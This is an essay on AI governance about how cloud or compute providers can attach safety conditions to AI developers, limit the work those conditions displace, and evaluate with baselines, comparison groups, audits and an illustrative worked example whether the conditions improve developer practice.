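The start-up would end up less safe if it took more than $24 million of the $40 million testing bill from its other safety work.

What a safety condition displaces probably depends on which skills it requires. Anthropic was able to move product engineers to security because many of them already knew how to build reliable software. Few product engineers can design a test for deception, so a condition requiring many such tests would draw on the same specialists who study how to prevent deception. The provider of compute or capital should find out beforehand what those specialists would stop doing. A developer that cannot hire more specialists may need fewer tests or a later start date.

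### Reducing the damage

A contract can set minimum levels for work that the condition might displace. The superalignment pledge shows how precise these minimums must be. The start-up might promise its safety researchers 50,000 hours on its newest chips every quarter, held in an account that only the head of safety research can use. The cloud company could meter the account, and an evaluator with inside access could check that the research was genuine. Privacy and fairness would need their own minimums, probably in staff time, as health may in IMF programmes.

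Minimums also make it harder to respond to an emergency. If every team had a protected budget, Anthropic could not have moved its staff so quickly in April. The contract could let the developer suspend a minimum for up to three months if it told the evaluator the reason and which work would stop. To protect open publication, it would be simpler to limit the provider's power to interfere, for example by giving it 30 days to object to details that would help an attacker.

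Shared audits would reduce the staff time needed to prove compliance. Anthropic has at least six large infrastructure partners. If each required its own evaluation, and each evaluation took 500 hours, the total would be 3,000 hours. One thorough evaluation that all six accepted might take 800. The evaluator could tell the partners only whether Anthropic had passed, which would keep its technical secrets from partners that compete with it. But one mistake would mislead all six, so a second team should repeat some of the work.

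Without lighter duties, the condition would price small recipients out. Taking the compute for monitoring from their allocations would also reduce the research they could do. If a public supercomputer applied OpenAI's 20 per cent overhead to a project with 1.4 million chip-hours, about 1.17 million would remain for research. The provider could supply the compute for monitoring separately, or limit monitoring to the riskiest projects.

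Size alone is a poor basis for an exemption, because small projects can be dangerous too. A hospital researcher who uses a model to classify scans might only need to secure an account, while a five-person company that trains a model to find software flaws should have to test it. The company's cloud provider could supply an evaluator and ready-made tests for free, so the company does not have to take its only security engineer off other work.

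## Testing whether a condition worked

To find out whether a safety condition made its customers safer, a cloud company has to estimate what they would have done without it. Counting the test reports they send in is easy, but the count doesn't show whether the condition changed anything. Most of the work comes before the condition starts, because nobody can run a surprise audit of past practices. An outside evaluator should do the evaluation, since the staff who designed the condition will want it to have worked.

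### Record what developers already do

The evaluator first records each developer's current practice. For a condition on safety testing, the record would cover which tests the developer ran on its last few models, who read the results and whether a result ever delayed a release. The evaluator should make this record before the provider announces the condition, because developers may start changing as soon as they hear of it. With Athena SWAN, for example, an evaluator who waited until just before the first competition that required an award would have missed much of the change.

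The evaluator should also save every public safety document, because developers revise them. *Silent Revision* (2026) compares every public version of 12 developers' safety frameworks and measures the share of important changes that the developers leave out of their accounts of the revisions. Anyone who relies on those accounts could miss the removal of a commitment.

### Use existing scorecards with care

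Public scorecards can supply part of the baseline. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that most of them made in 2023. It divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company offers rewards to outsiders who find weaknesses in its AI systems. A company got a point only if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. The average score was 53 per cent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13.

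Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights. The paper gives the average as 17 per cent in one place and 23 per cent in another, because it scores the software company Palantir at zero in the first and 100 per cent in the second. Either figure could understate how well companies protect their weights, since some may not disclose their defences to avoid helping thieves. The highest average, 92 per cent for labelling AI-generated sound and images, is inflated because companies that make no such models got full marks.

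Wang and colleagues scored the companies only once, after the companies had made their commitments, so the scores cannot show whether the commitments changed anything. The scores can serve as a baseline for a condition that starts later, although they are now two years old.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is newer and covers more subjects. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, news reports, test results and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven experts then graded the companies in six areas, using 37 indicators. Anthropic scored highest, with a C+ (2.66 out of 4.3). The weakest area was preparation for extreme risks from future AI, in which no company scored above D+.

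The Future of Life Institute publishes its *AI Safety Index* about twice a year, so an evaluator might hope to compare editions. The previous edition came out in December 2025.

| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | Both times |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | Both times |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | Both times |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | 2026 only |
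| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | Both times |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | Neither time |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | 2025 only |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | Neither time |
| Mistral | Not included | 0.33 | No |

The average score fell from 1.56 to 1.27, but about two-fifths of that drop came from adding Mistral. The institute also added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and two experts left the panel while another joined. Meta, the only company whose score rose, had just started answering the survey, while xAI had stopped. Survey participation cannot explain all the score changes, because DeepSeek answered neither time and its score fell slightly more than xAI's. To measure a real change, an evaluator would have the same people score both years' evidence on the same indicators.

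A single earlier year can also be a misleading baseline. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. A condition introduced after the 2023 scores would have appeared to raise the average by 21 points after one year but by only about 4 after two. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports and engaged more with the index scored considerably higher, so part of any rise may only reflect more effort on reporting.

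### Find similar developers without the condition

Developers may be improving anyway, for example because testing tools are getting better or an accident has alarmed them. The evaluator therefore subtracts the change among similar developers that are not under the condition:

estimated effect = change among recipients − change among other developers

Developers that are already careful accept safety conditions more readily, so a provider may have chosen good recipients without changing their practices. For example, the seven companies that first signed the White House commitments, in July 2023, scored 69 per cent on average, against 45 per cent for the eight that signed that September. Both groups had more than 15 months to act before the scoring, so Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices already fitted the commitments better.

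Subtracting each group's starting score removes a constant gap between the groups, but the comparison will still mislead if careful developers also improve faster. The evaluator should therefore check whether the two groups were improving at the same rate for a year or two before the condition began.

The developers also need to be similar enough for the same measure to suit both. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, objected that the index did not suit its approach to development, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Some safeguards do work only when the developer keeps control of the model, although Mistral also had an obvious reason to object because it came last. An evaluator comparing Mistral with a closed developer could instead measure something both can do, such as testing models before release.

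A new law that starts at the same time as the condition is harder to deal with. The Future of Life Institute found that five large developers published fuller safety frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. If a cloud company had introduced a condition that spring, it could easily have attributed the improvement to the condition. Subtracting the comparison group's change from the recipients' change removes the law's effect only if the law affects both groups equally. If the recipients are large developers that the law covers and the comparison group consists of small ones that it exempts, the law's effect will look like an effect of the condition. The evaluator should compare developers under the same law, or the provider could start the condition at least six months before or after the law.

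### Choose measures that are hard to stage

A measure based on public documents misses badly run tests, results that managers ignored and security work that developers keep secret. It can also rise while developers promise less. Of the five developers that published fuller frameworks, four had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause development as danger approached, so scorers who rewarded detail could have raised those four companies' marks.

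Many promises are also too vague to check. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, assessed 12 frameworks on 65 criteria and found that vague commitments made it hard to tell whether companies had kept them. The evaluator should ask questions with a definite answer, such as whether the developer finished a named test before it released a named model.

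Surprise audits are the best way to answer such questions. The auditors should visit developers under the condition and developers outside it, preferably without knowing which are which. Developers outside the condition have little reason to let them in, so the cloud company may have to pay those developers or put a right to audit in every customer's contract.

Outside tests of released models are cheaper. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how reliably models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It combines four public tests with a new one that checks whether the refusals withstand common tricks for getting around them. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that another tracker found large differences in how leading models behave as autonomous agents. A developer cannot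 raise these scores by writing better documents, although it could train a model to do well on the public tests. Refusal tests also don't measure whether a thief could steal the model.

### Track what the condition leaves out

The evaluator should measure progress on at least two goals that the condition does not mention. It can choose them by considering what money, staff time or attention the developer will use to comply, and whether small developers will stop applying. If the condition requires testing, the evaluator might track the hours staff spend on other safety research and the days they take to fix a security flaw.

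The provider will probably have to collect these figures itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a survey of the whole field, notes that no standardised data exist for tracking fairness, privacy or explainability over time. It also notes that gains in privacy can reduce fairness and gains in safety can reduce accuracy.

If developers know which two goals the evaluator is tracking, they can protect those and neglect others. The evaluator could collect data on ten goals, choose two at random and leave a sealed record of the choice with the contract's arbiter until the end of the year.

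### Decide in advance what counts as failure

An evaluator with many measures can usually find one that improved. If each of ten unrelated measures has a 5 per cent chance of showing an effect by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. Before the condition starts, the evaluator should therefore name the main measure, the date of the final check and the result that would count as failure.

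For a testing condition, the cloud company might agree that the condition has failed if either of these is true after a year:

- Surprise audits show that the share of required tests that recipients ran properly rose by less than 10 percentage points more than among other developers.
- Recipients' hours on safety research that the condition does not require fell by more than 5 per cent, compared with the change among other developers.

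The company should also say what it will do if the condition doesn't work, such as rewriting or dropping it. Otherwise it may keep a useless condition because withdrawing it would be embarrassing.

### A worked example

Suppose the cloud company applies the condition to some of its customers and gets these invented results a year later:

| Measure | Recipients: before | Recipients: after | Others: before | Others: after | Estimated effect |
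|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure score out of 100 | 50 | 68 | 48 | 60 | +6 points |
| Tests run properly, according to surprise audits | 70% | 75% | 70% | 75% | None |
| Hours on safety research that the condition does not require | 20,000 | 18,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 | −10% |

The company might want to announce that its customers' disclosure scores rose by 18 points. But the other developers improved by 12 points without the condition, so the estimated effect is:

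(68 − 50) − (60 − 48) = 6 points

A six-point gap is small, amounting to less than two of the indicators on a scorecard with 30 equally weighted ones. The two people who scored each company for Wang and colleagues initially disagreed on about a quarter of the scores, so part of a gap this small could come from how the scorers read the documents.

The audits found no difference between the groups, so the six points may be paper compliance. The evaluator can check which indicators rose. If the recipients gained their points by publishing testing policies but ran no more tests than anyone else, paper compliance is the most likely explanation. If the points came from reporting incidents faster, the improvement could be real, because the audits covered only tests.

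Safety research that the condition did not require fell by 10 per cent among the recipients and did not change elsewhere, which suggests that the condition displaced it. Staff records would help confirm this. If the missing 2,000 hours went into writing reports for the cloud company, the condition took up useful research time and produced no extra testing. But if one recipient had just finished a large research project, the condition may not have caused the fall.

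The condition has failed on both counts under the company's own rules. A reasonable next step would be to ask for fewer reports and pay a second team to repeat some of the tests.

### What to do when there are few developers

There are only a handful of frontier developers, so even a careful comparison may not show whether a condition worked. Suppose the worked example had four developers in each group, and the changes in their disclosure scores had a standard deviation of 10 points. The 95 per cent margin of error would then be about 17 points either way, so the evaluator could not distinguish an effect of six points from zero. The evaluator would need about 44 developers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of that size.

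Staggered starts make better use of a small number of customers. A cloud company with six customers could introduce the condition for two of them at a time, six months apart, in a random order. Those still waiting would be the comparison group. If each pair improved only after its own start date, a new law or a general trend would be an unlikely explanation. There are 90 ways to assign six customers to three start dates, two per date, so if the condition had no effect, the random order would match the order of improvement only once in 90 times. If the waiting customers start preparing early, the effect will look smaller than it is.

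Public compute programmes can use a lottery because they have more recipients. The British call for cloud credits, for example, was meant for about 20 businesses. The government should choose the winners in the usual way and then draw lots to decide which of them get the safety condition. If it instead drew lots for the compute and attached the condition to every award, it could not separate the effect of the condition from the effect of the compute. Even a well-run lottery would leave some doubt about whether the condition would work for frontier developers, which have far more staff and face much stronger commercial pressure.

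For a single large developer, the evaluator can trace how individual decisions were made. Suppose the developer delayed a release by three weeks after the condition began. The evaluator would read the messages and minutes from that period and interview the people involved to establish when they decided on the delay. If managers had planned to release the model and changed their minds after seeing the results of the required test, the condition probably mattered. If they had already postponed the release because of a software fault, the condition did not cause the delay.

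The evaluator should write down beforehand what it would expect to see under each explanation, because people tend to remember their own motives as better than they were. The evaluator also needs access to internal records, which an embedded team like METR's at Anthropic might have.

Case histories can reveal failures that a scorecard would miss. Microsoft and OpenAI could have earned full marks for having a joint safety board, even though Microsoft bypassed it when testing Bing. But one case cannot show how often a condition fails, and a developer asked to suggest cases will offer its best ones. The evaluator should pick releases at random from a complete list that includes those that went ahead on schedule.
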